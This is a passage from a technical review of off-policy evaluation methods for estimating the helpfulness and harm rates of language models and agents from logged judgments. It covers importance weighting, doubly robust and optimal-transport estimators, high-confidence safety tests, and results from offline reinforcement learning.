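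$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SetIPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\nu(S_i \mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i \mid x_i)}\;\pi(a_i^* \mid S_i, x_i)$$

Here $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are the two models' probabilities of showing the set $S_i$ in any order, and the last factor is the candidate's probability of putting the person's favorite, $a_i^*$, first. If the person sees all the possible responses, the set has probability 1 under both models, so the weights have no effect. For the example prompt, with A as the favorite, the estimate is then 0.60.

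Bhargava and colleagues first tested the estimators on synthetic problems with seven possible responses, where they could calculate the true values. When the reward model had the right form, the doubly robust version of the set-based estimator had the smallest absolute error. When they added noise to the reward model's inputs, the direct method became worse than the weighted estimators, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected. On ranking policies, the set-based doubly robust estimator was always among the best, and the direct method was too when the reward model was correct. They left the rewards from RLHF and DPO out of the absolute-error comparison because these did poorly. Those rewards measure something like the exponent in the preference formula, whereas the target is a probability.

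The language-model test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular models. Phi3 was the behavior policy, and the candidates ranged from mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3 to Llama3 alone. With more than two responses per list, the set-based weighted estimator had the smallest error. With two responses, the direct method did well because people's preferences between the top two were close to even, so a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right. Ordinary weighting was the worst at every list length.

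In this test, the researchers computed each model's probabilities for the seven stored responses and rescaled them to sum to 1, without having either model write anything. The candidate therefore could not give a response that was missing from the data. This makes it a fair test of the statistics, but a released model can write responses that are not in the data.

### What length does to the weights

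A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is a product as well:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the candidate makes every token in a 200-token response 1.05 times as likely as the behavior policy did. The weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If the ratio is 0.95, the weight is about 0.00004. In a log of 1,000 responses, a single harmful one with the larger weight would add 17 to an estimate of a rate that cannot exceed 1. A log with no such response would give an estimate near zero. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many possible logs would be correct, but a developer has only one log. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1, but one response can then determine almost all of it.

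The calculation assumes that the ratios for all tokens fall on the same side of 1. If each ratio were randomly 1.05 or 0.95, they would mostly cancel, and about two thirds of the weights would fall between 0.4 and 1.6. But tuning shifts a model in consistent directions, and real ratios can be far more extreme. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured them for agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Across four sets of tasks, the weights for complete runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

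Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that the problem persists even after the usual statistical repairs. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and evaluated five model configurations, treating GPT-5's ratings as the truth. One configuration was a clone of the model that had produced the log, so all of its weights should have been 1. But the recomputed token probabilities were unreliable, which made the weights uneven and cut the effective sample size to 26% of the log's nominal size. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised effective sample sizes from below 1% to above 80%. They expected this to fix the method, but it still put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than chance. They attribute this to poor coverage. For the configurations that clearly differed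 from the logging model, only 19–49% of the logged responses resembled what the candidate typically writes.

The direct method ordered 94.4% of the pairs correctly. The doubly robust estimator was slightly behind at 94.1%, because its weighted correction mostly added noise. In this version of the direct method, each configuration wrote new responses, and a cheap language-model judge scored them. The judge's scores had been adjusted to match a small sample of GPT-5's ratings of the logging model's responses. The method therefore reused a scoring rule but still required running the candidate.

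A scoring rule can fail on a new model too. One of the five configurations was deliberately unhelpful, and its true average rating was 0.31 lower than the adjusted judge predicted. Landesberg and Narayan detected this with an audit that compares predicted and trusted ratings on a sample of each candidate's own responses. The audit is sensible, but it needs new trusted ratings for every candidate, which off-policy evaluation was supposed to avoid.

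### Estimating a preference over the old model

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, kept the probability weights but applied them to a different quantity, the probability that a judge prefers the candidate's response to one from the reference model. Their data are pairs of responses from the reference model, with $z_i = 1$ if the judge preferred the first. A preference model $\hat g$ predicts that choice, and need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The direct estimate pairs new responses from the candidate with the logged ones and averages the predictions. The correction then simplifies to

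$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(w_i^{(1)} - w_i^{(2)}\Big)\Big(z_i - \hat g(x_i, y_i^{(1)}, y_i^{(2)})\Big)$$

where $w_i^{(1)}$ and $w_i^{(2)}$ are the weights of the two responses. A surprising choice by the judge changes the estimate only if the candidate has moved toward one of the responses more than the other.

Xu and colleagues prove that, if the weights have a fixed upper limit, the bias is on the order of the error in the reference model's probabilities multiplied by the error in the preference model. If each is off by about 10%, the bias is around 1%. With enough data, and if both errors shrink quickly enough, no standard estimator can have a smaller mean squared error than theirs.

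The researchers tested this on movie reviews. They fine-tuned a small model to write reviews, had a sentiment classifier judge pairs of them, and used DPO to produce a candidate model that wrote more positive ones. The classifier preferred the candidate's reviews to the reference model's with a probability of 0.681. The researchers then tried to estimate this number with four versions of the estimator, running 500 simulations. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reference probabilities by taking them from the model before fine-tuning. The error was large when both parts were spoiled, and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs. It was much smaller when either part was intact, and close to zero by 1,500 pairs when both were.

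Xu and colleagues could supply an exact preference model or exact probabilities because they had built the whole system themselves. A developer reusing old human judgments usually has only an approximate preference model, and may also have only approximate probabilities if the responses came from several models or from another company's model. An error of 1% per token in those probabilities, always in the same direction, would change the weight of a 200-token response by a factor of about 7. The estimate also only compares the candidate with its predecessor. If the judges compared responses only for harmfulness, it would measure how often the candidate seems safer than its predecessor, but both could be unsafe (an inference from the definition).

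### Weighting by meaning

Xiang and colleagues replaced the probability ratios altogether. They argue that two models may rarely write the same sequence of words but often write responses with similar meanings. Their method, OTROPE, uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. It works in five steps:

1. Collect responses from the old model with human labels, and a larger number of unlabeled responses from the candidate.
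2. Have automatic judges predict the label of every response in both sets.
3. Compute an embedding for each prompt and response together.
4. Find weights $w_i^*$ for the labeled responses, none negative and all summing to 1, that make the weighted collection as close as possible to the candidate's responses.
5. Average the predictions for the candidate's responses, and add the weighted average of the judges' errors on the labeled ones.

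The measure of closeness in step 4 comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of material into a new shape with as little effort as possible. Here the cost of a move depends on the distance between embeddings. The final estimate has the same form as the doubly robust one:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^*\,\big(g^*(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

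where $z$ is a prompt with its response and $g^*$ is the human label. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the weights to speed up the calculation. Without smoothing, the formula has a simple solution: each of the candidate's responses gives its whole share of the weight to the nearest labeled response.

This can help in the example when nobody has labeled C. Suppose the automatic judges correctly predict 0 for the refusal but predict 0.5 for each harmful answer, so their average prediction for the candidate is 0.20. Probability weighting would nearly ignore their error on B, because B has almost no probability under the candidate. But C has the same meaning as B, so a good embedding places the two close together, and B receives C's share of the weight. The refusal then gets a weight of 0.60 and B gets 0.40. The correction is $0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, which brings the estimated harm rate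 to the correct 0.40.

The main assumption is that the automatic judges' errors change gradually across the embedding space. If the judges were right about B and unsure only about C, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.205. The method also assumes overlap, meaning that the old model produces responses near everything the candidate produces. Under these conditions, the estimate converges to the true value as both sets grow. It also converges if the automatic judges become accurate everywhere, even with poor weights. Convergence can be slow, because one part of the error shrinks as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is the number of dimensions in which the embeddings effectively vary. With 10 such dimensions, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many labels.

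The real-data tests used human preferences from Chatbot Arena and from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The target was a model's win rate, meaning how often its responses beat those of a pool of opponents. The automatic judges were small models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and their judgments were combined by a weighted vote. The table gives the mean absolute error over 10 runs, so 0.049 means the estimated win rate was off by 4.9 percentage points on average.

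| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| PPI++ | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.196 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| One large judge (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

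The first two columns are from RewardBench 2 and the others from Chatbot Arena. OTROPE has the lowest error in every column. Both of its parts matter. In the first column's setting, the error was 0.256 with the automatic judges alone and 0.258 with the reweighted human labels alone. PPI++ probably does poorly on Chatbot Arena because it tends to fall back on the labels when predictions are weak, and those labels describe the old model.

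OTROPE's lead is less reliable than it looks from the averages. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its error had a standard deviation of 0.077 across runs, compared with 0.003 or less for the doubly robust estimator and prediction-powered inference, so a single OTROPE run could easily have a larger error than theirs. The weighted methods were also at a disadvantage because the models' true probabilities were unavailable and a classifier had to estimate the ratios. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the embedding with simple word counts, OTROPE was best or tied for best in three of four comparisons, and the doubly robust estimator was best in the fourth.

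The assumption about gradual change is the weakest point when predicting harm. Changing one quantity can make harmless instructions dangerous while barely changing their embedding. Liu and colleagues rejected ready-made embeddings for their method because a single negation can reverse a text's consequences without moving its embedding far. Suppose the judges are again unsure about both harmful answers, but the embedding places C nearer to the refusal than to B, perhaps because C opens with a polite warning. B's weight would then be only 0.01, the correction would almost vanish, and the estimated harm rate would fall from 40% to about 20%.

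### Judgments from ordinary use

All of these estimators assume that a given response would have received the same judgment, on average, whichever model wrote it. That is reasonable when a developer assigns responses to hired annotators at random. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) explains why ratings from ordinary users can violate this assumption. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. The ratings then partly reflect who chose the model, and a larger log does not remove this bias.

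Their remedy is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, together with a replay of each model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how users rate a given response when they have not chosen the model, and the replay shows which responses each model gives. If $r^*(x,m)$ is the average rating of response $m$ to prompt $x$ in the experiment, the value of model $a$ on that prompt is

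$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{replay}(x,a)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big]$$

Jin and Syrgkanis proved that these two sources are enough. The log can only reduce the estimation error, and none of the six ways they tried to use it was best in every case. The theorem covers single responses, not conversations in which the user reacts to what the model wrote, and only models that took part in the experiment. Applying it before release would therefore mean giving the candidate model to some real users, which may be acceptable for a summarizer but is harder to justify when testing whether a model is safe.

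### Agents and delayed feedback

For an agent, probability ratios multiply over every action in a task. Human feedback often comes only at the end, so the final rating is multiplied by the ratios for the entire sequence, which increases the variance. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides the final rating into estimated rewards for the individual steps. These rewards must add up to the rating, and steps that look alike in a learned representation should get similar rewards. Any of the standard estimators can then use them. An early reward is multiplied only by the ratios up to its own step, which reduces the variance under conditions given in the paper.

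Their experiments involved people but no language models. In one, software adjusted the strength of electrical brain stimulation for four patients with Parkinson's disease, and the final score combined the patient's satisfaction with measurements of hand speed and tremor. In the other, a tutoring program chose whether students should solve each of 12 problems alone, solve it with hints or read the solution. The researchers used four years of data from 1,148 students as the log to predict how much students would learn under four policies used in the fifth year. Dividing up the final score reduced the weighted estimator's error from 0.77 to 0.57 and raised its rank correlation with the true results from 0.40 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Dividing up the score did not help the estimator identify the single best policy.

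These results are encouraging for outcomes that matter to people, but the tutor had only three actions to choose from, and clinicians had screened the brain-stimulation policies for safety before testing them. That experiment therefore shows that logs can be used to distinguish between acceptable policies, but doesn't show whether they could have been used to identify a dangerous one.

Liu and colleagues instead train a world model, a learned simulation of the agent's environment, on logged runs by other agents. This lets them evaluate a new agent without running it in the real environment. The new agent receives a simulated observation, such as a web page in a shopping task, and chooses an action. The world model then generates the next observation, and this repeats until the task ends. A separate part of the model predicts the rewards, and the estimate is the average total reward over many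 simulated runs.

Earlier simulators wrote each observation one token at a time, so an early mistake could cause errors in the rest. Liu and colleagues use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines the whole observation at once in a compressed numerical form. An adapter then converts the result into input the agent can process. They steer the refinement toward observations that fit the action just taken, and toward ones that lead to futures in which the agent would assign high probability to its own later actions.

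The second kind of steering is questionable. In a real environment, the next web page depends on what the agent has just done, not on what it would do later. The exact reweighting formula is consistent with this, because it divides the new agent's probabilities by those of the logged agents, and that ratio averages to 1 over possible futures. Liu and colleagues drop the division because they treat the logged agents' probabilities as unknown. Judging from their formulas, the simulation can then favor situations that the agent handles confidently, which could hide failures in unfamiliar ones. The steering did help in their tests, where removing it lowered the rank correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30.

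They compared the estimates with real runs on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. For most comparisons, they made five versions of an agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The world model's rank correlation with the true scores averaged 0.82 over six set-ups and was never below 0.67. Ordinary weighting averaged −0.61, so it tended to rank the agents in reverse order, even though the researchers gave it the logged agents' actual probabilities. With only five versions per set-up, these correlations are imprecise, and the 95% interval for one household test runs from −0.91 to 1. The scores also measured task success, and an agent can complete a purchase while doing something harmful.

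### A safety test with a confidence level

The estimators above mostly produce a best guess, but a developer deciding on a release may prefer a limit that the true value is unlikely to exceed. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a limit into training. Like Dai and colleagues in Safe RLHF, they fit one model to comparisons of helpfulness and another, the cost model $C$, to comparisons of harmfulness. They use one part of the prompts to train a candidate to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold, and the rest for a final test.

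In the test, the cost model scores the candidate's responses to $m$ held-out prompts. If $\bar c$ is the average score after subtracting the threshold and $s$ is the standard deviation, the upper limit is

$$U = \bar c + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the risk the developer accepts. If $U$ is zero or less, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. Suppose the average is −0.5, the standard deviation is 4 and $\delta$ is 10%. With 1,000 prompts the limit is −0.34 and the candidate passes. With 50 prompts it is 0.23, and the same candidate fails because there is too little evidence.

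Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold. The proof treats the average score as normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples unless a few extreme scores dominate. They also show how to replace this assumption with a bound that needs only a known range for the scores. The guarantee requires users to send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and the researchers note that users may rephrase harmful requests to get around a model's defenses. The guarantee also covers only a single test. If a developer trained a new candidate after each failure and tested ten unsafe ones, each with up to a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 65%.

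The most important condition is that the cost model measures harm. The theorem limits the average learned cost, so if the cost model was never trained on a certain kind of harmful response and scores it as harmless, more test prompts will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The learned costs also have no fixed zero, because Chittepu and colleagues trained only on comparisons. They left out the extra training terms in Safe RLHF that pushed the cost up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones. Adding a constant to every cost could therefore turn a pass into a failure without changing the training loss.

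In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted risk of 10%, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test can reject an unsafe one. In a single run at each of five thresholds, a larger model trained this way met all of them, while one trained with Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. These checks also used the learned cost model to define safety, so they test the statistical procedure but not how well the cost model's scores match human judgments of harm.

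## The warning from offline reinforcement learning

The estimators for logged judgments work best when the new model behaves much like the old one. Researchers in control and robotics have long studied what happens when it does not, usually with a policy that moves a simulated robot and data recorded from other policies moving the same robot. They have found that a value function learned from a fixed dataset can be badly wrong about actions missing from the data, usually by overestimating their value. These results suggest that a language model could look safe to its developer because no judge ever saw the harmful things it writes. Several mechanisms produce these errors, and only some of them are present in a language model.

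### How errors spread from unseen actions

Control data consist of single steps: a situation $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. To learn the value of a policy $\pi$, a neural network repeatedly adjusts its estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward a target:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

This is a Bellman update. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The reward and the next situation come from the data, but the next action $a'$ comes from the policy under evaluation. If the data contain no example of that action in that situation, the network has to extrapolate the action's value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

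Suppose a robot takes a step, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a ledge. In every stored run, the robot stops at the ledge. The new policy jumps, which earns nothing more, but the network estimates that jumping is worth 8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the step before the ledge is $1 + 0.99 \times 8 = 8.92$, although its true value is 1. If an earlier step also earns 1 and leads to this one, its target becomes 9.83 instead of 1.99. The data record the rewards for both steps correctly, but both estimates are wrong. More examples of robots stopping at the ledge would not correct them.

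Missing data are the simplest cause of extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues describe two others. When an action has random consequences, the frequency of each one in a small dataset can differ from its true probability. Training also gives the most weight to the actions that are most common in the data, so the network may estimate an action's value poorly if the old policy rarely took it, even if the new policy takes it constantly. Giving rare actions more weight helps only if the data contain some examples of them.

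They tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. DDPG trains a value network together with a policy network, which learns to choose the actions that the value network scores highest. In each experiment, one agent controlled the robot and stored its experience, and a second agent learned only from the stored data. The experiments differed in where the data came from:

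- The first agent's entire training run of 1 million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to make the data varied.
- The first agent's experience as it trained, with both agents learning from the same data at the same time.
- One million steps by an agent that was already an expert.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The shared-data result is the most surprising because the two agents used the same algorithm on identical data, yet the second did far worse in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the differences between the agents' initial policies were enough to cause this gap. With expert data, the second agent soon began to take actions that the expert never took, because its value network overestimated their value.

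Their remedy is to restrict the policy to actions resembling those in the data. They proved that this eliminates extrapolation error if there are finitely many situations, actions have no random consequences, and the policy never leaves the situations and actions in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the idea on Atari games. Existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the data, while a version of the restricted method did better than all of them. The strongest algorithms also had stable value estimates.

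Text meets the condition about random consequences but rarely the one about staying within the data, because most of what a candidate writes will be new.

### Why the errors are usually too high

An extrapolated value can be too low as easily as too high, but choosing the action with the highest estimate creates an upward bias. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If a policy picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate averages about 1.54, even though the action's true value is zero. The average is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

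Bellman updates can accumulate this bias. Suppose all ten actions lead to the same next situation, where the policy faces another choice of the same kind. The target then already includes an average overestimate of 1.54 from the later choice, and the earlier choice adds another 1.54. After ten such steps without discounting, the estimate is too high by 15.4 on average. For a fixed policy that ignores the estimates, errors would also add up over ten steps, typically to about 3.2, but the total would be as likely to be negative as positive.

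An agent that can act in its environment corrects its estimate of an overrated action by trying the action and getting less reward than it predicted. Fujimoto and colleagues note that some optimism may help such an agent, because it encourages exploration. An agent that learns only from stored data can't try the action, so the error remains and the policy continues to favor it.

### What counts as enough data

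Coverage needs an exact definition before anyone can prove how much data a reliable estimate requires. The most common one is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy reaches a situation and takes an action there, and how often that combination occurs in the data. If $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ does so at step $t$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the data, then

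$$C_{\pi} = \max_{t,\,s,\,a} \frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{all}} = \max_{\pi} C_{\pi}$$

The coefficient $C_{\pi}$ describes coverage of a single policy, and $C_{\text{all}}$ describes coverage of every policy. Much of the theory needs $C_{\text{all}}$ to be small and usually also assumes Bellman completeness, which means that applying a Bellman update to any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a larger network can violate this assumption more severely than a smaller one.

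In the three-response example, if the data are the reference model's own responses, the tuned model's $C_{\pi}$ is 1.95, the importance weight of the reworded harmful answer C. A model that always gives C would have a ratio of 5, because C makes up only 20% of the data. No policy can have a higher ratio, so $C_{\text{all}} = 5$. If the data contained only A and B, both coefficients would be infinite.

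Covering every policy is infeasible for real text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses. At least one of them must make up no more than one part in 2.5 billion of the data, and one possible policy gives that response every time, so $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least 2.5 billion (an inference from the definition). A developer can only hope to cover a particular candidate. If a whole response counts as one action, $C_{\pi}$ is the candidate's largest possible importance weight, so it also tends to grow very rapidly with length.

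### What the lower bounds prove

Two theoretical papers show that, for certain problems, no algorithm can succeed without an enormous amount of data, so failure on these problems can't be explained by a bad algorithm.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the Q-function of every policy is an exact linear function of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe each situation and action. The second is that the data cover all directions in the feature space as evenly as possible. In ordinary prediction problems, these assumptions are enough for accurate estimates from a modest sample. But for a task with $H$ steps, any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

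The proof uses a situation that never appears in the data. Its features combine those of $d/2$ situations that do appear, scaled so that its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs. Any error in estimating their values grows by the same factor at every step. With $d = 20$ features and ten steps, errors grow by a factor of 100,000. To distinguish a policy worth 0 from a policy worth 1, the algorithm must then determine whether a coin lands heads 50% or 50.0005% of the time, which takes on the order of 10 billion samples.

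Wang and colleagues also identify conditions that avoid the problem, including completeness and a small shift between the data and the policy under evaluation. The squared error of the basic method is proportional to a product with one factor per step. Each factor measures how far the policy's next action goes beyond what the data cover. If every factor is 1.1, the product over 50 steps is 117. With a single step, errors can't compound, and ordinary linear regression works.

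The data in this construction omit the situations that matter most, but learning can fail even with good coverage (a small $C_{\text{all}}$). *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) gives another construction, in which $C_{\text{all}}$ is at most 16 and there are only two possible value functions, both known to the algorithm. The number of samples the algorithm needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations.

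The policy first chooses between two options. One gives a known reward, and the other leads to one of a hidden subset of many intermediate situations. In one version of the problem, half of the situations belong to the subset, and each leads to a reward of 1 with probability 1/4. In the other version, a quarter belong to it, and each leads to that reward with probability 1/2. The second option's expected reward is therefore twice as high in the second version. But the data sample all the intermediate situations equally, including those that no policy can reach, so a reward of 1 follows one time in eight in both versions, and the other outcomes are also equally common in both. To tell the versions apart, an algorithm would have to see the same situations several times, which rarely happens when there are so many. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because the data from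 irrelevant situations obscure the difference. They show that it affects estimating the value of a fixed policy as well as finding a good one.

This proof requires random transitions. When transitions are deterministic, as they are when a model adds tokens to a text, a known algorithm succeeds if $C_{\text{all}}$ is small, but $C_{\text{all}}$ is astronomically large for text. Determinism alone does not remove the difficulty either, because the hard case constructed by Wang and colleagues has deterministic transitions. The form of the data is a more useful difference. Both papers assume data made up of separate steps, whereas preference data contain complete responses, each judged as a whole. Foster and colleagues leave open whether complete sequences would avoid their bound.

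### Pessimism

If unseen actions tend to look too good, an obvious response is to lower their estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

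Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of actions the policy would take, and the second raises the values of actions in the data, so the two cancel where the policy and the data agree. The last term is the ordinary Bellman error. A simpler version omits the second term.

For a single response with a known average reward $r$, the solution is

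$$\hat Q(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the behavior policy. The simpler version omits the "$-1$". With the same 1-or-0 reward as before and $\alpha$ set to 0.1, the example looks like this:

| Response | True reward | Simpler version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe refusal | 1 | 0.880 | 0.980 |
| B: harmful answer | 0 | −0.003 | 0.097 |
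| C: same harmful answer, reworded | 0 | −0.195 | −0.095 |
| Average for the tuned model | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.552 |

Both averages are below the true value of 0.60. The corresponding harm rates, 54.8% and 44.8%, are above the true rate of 40%, because a lower bound on this reward gives an upper bound on harm. The full version gives the closer bound, but it overrates B, which the tuned model has almost stopped giving, so its guarantee applies only to the average.

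The general theorem covers many steps and limited data. With high probability, for every situation in the dataset,

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; V^{\pi}(s) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t D(s_t)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s_t)}}\Big], \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where both sums start from $s_0 = s$, $n(s)$ counts how often situation $s$ appears in the data, and $c$ depends on the noise, the size of the rewards and the discount. The first sum is the penalty for leaving the data, and the second allows for sampling error. The estimate is a true lower bound only when the penalty is at least as large as the sampling error.

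This requires the behavior policy to sometimes take every action that the new policy takes, because otherwise $D(s)$ is infinite. The strength $\alpha$ must also be large enough, and how large depends on $c$, which a developer would have to estimate. If the new policy is very close to the old one, $D(s)$ is nearly zero and even a large $\alpha$ may not cover the sampling error. When an algorithm trains the policy and the values together, the policy must also change slowly. The basic proof assumes that the algorithm can store a separate value for each situation and action. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear functions and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

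They also checked the bound on the hopping robot by subtracting each policy's true value from its predicted value. A positive number means the prediction was too high. The column names refer to the skill of the policies that produced the data.

| Method | Medium and expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning, full version | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| Conservative Q-learning, simpler version | −151 | −23 | −157 |
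| BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest of 20 value networks | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
| Lowest of 2 value networks | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |

Only the conservative methods stayed below the true value. Taking the lowest estimate from several networks is a common guard against overestimation, but here even the lowest estimate was enormously too high, probably because the networks had learned from the same data and made the same errors. Training several copies of a reward model to measure its uncertainty may fail for the same reason, though this is an inference, since these were value networks trained with Bellman updates.

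Pessimism has a drawback too. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the gap between the conservative value and the true value depends on the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one, the quantity $D(s)$ above. This divergence measures how much the policies differ, but not whether the difference is harmful. The same paper reports that conservative Q-learning performed worse on two robot tasks as the share of random actions in the data increased.

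For long responses, the gap can make the bound useless. Suppose the candidate differs from the old model by a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each token, regardless of the preceding tokens. Over 200 tokens, the divergence for the whole response is $1.01^{200} - 1$, or about 6.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a perfectly safe model could appear to have a harm rate of 63%. Penalizing each token separately would reduce the total penalty to 0.2, but the estimate would then depend on Bellman updates between tokens.

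### How the estimators perform on benchmarks

The lower bounds describe worst-case problems, and ordinary problems may be easier. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) measured how well six types of estimator perform on simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. Each task had a fixed dataset and between 10 and 96 policies to evaluate. To find the true values, the researchers ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes.

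The benchmark, DOPE, has two parts. In the first, the data come from the whole course of other agents' training, including failures, and the policies being evaluated learned from those same data, so coverage is good. In the second, the data come from sources such as random actions and human demonstrations, and the policies learned separately, so they may behave quite differently from anything in the data. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation between estimated and true values of 0.69 for the first part and 0.25 for the second.

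No estimator came close to perfect on any measure. With good coverage, learned simulators of the environment and fitted Q-evaluation, which applies the Bellman update to a fixed policy, were the best. Both were clearly better than the methods based on importance weights. In the harder part, a version of fitted Q-evaluation had the smallest errors and was best at picking a good policy, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. No method had a small error on tasks where a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, and only importance sampling kept a correlation above zero.

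Fu and colleagues also looked at how the two best methods failed. The learned simulator failed by giving all the policies similar values, while fitted Q-evaluation failed by greatly overestimating the values of poor policies. The second failure would be more dangerous in a safety evaluation, because the worst models would look acceptable. It also shows that evaluation without any maximization can still produce overestimates when the data are thin.

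DOPE may understate the accuracy of importance weighting, because the researchers had to estimate the behavior policy from the data. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the behavior policy's true probabilities and reported more accurate results for importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator. A developer who logs a model's probabilities has the same advantage if the logged values are accurate.

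Recent work still relies heavily on these tests. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) evaluates ten policies per task on robot data from the harder part of DOPE, and its baselines include fitted Q-evaluation, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) takes five baselines and all its measures from DOPE. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compares ordinary value estimation with a method that estimates the distribution of future rewards. In a small simulation with very heavy-tailed rewards, all 400 of the new method's estimates fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while a notable share of the ordinary estimates fell outside that range and missed the true mean. Harm labels of 0 or 1 don't have heavy tails, although a severity score might.

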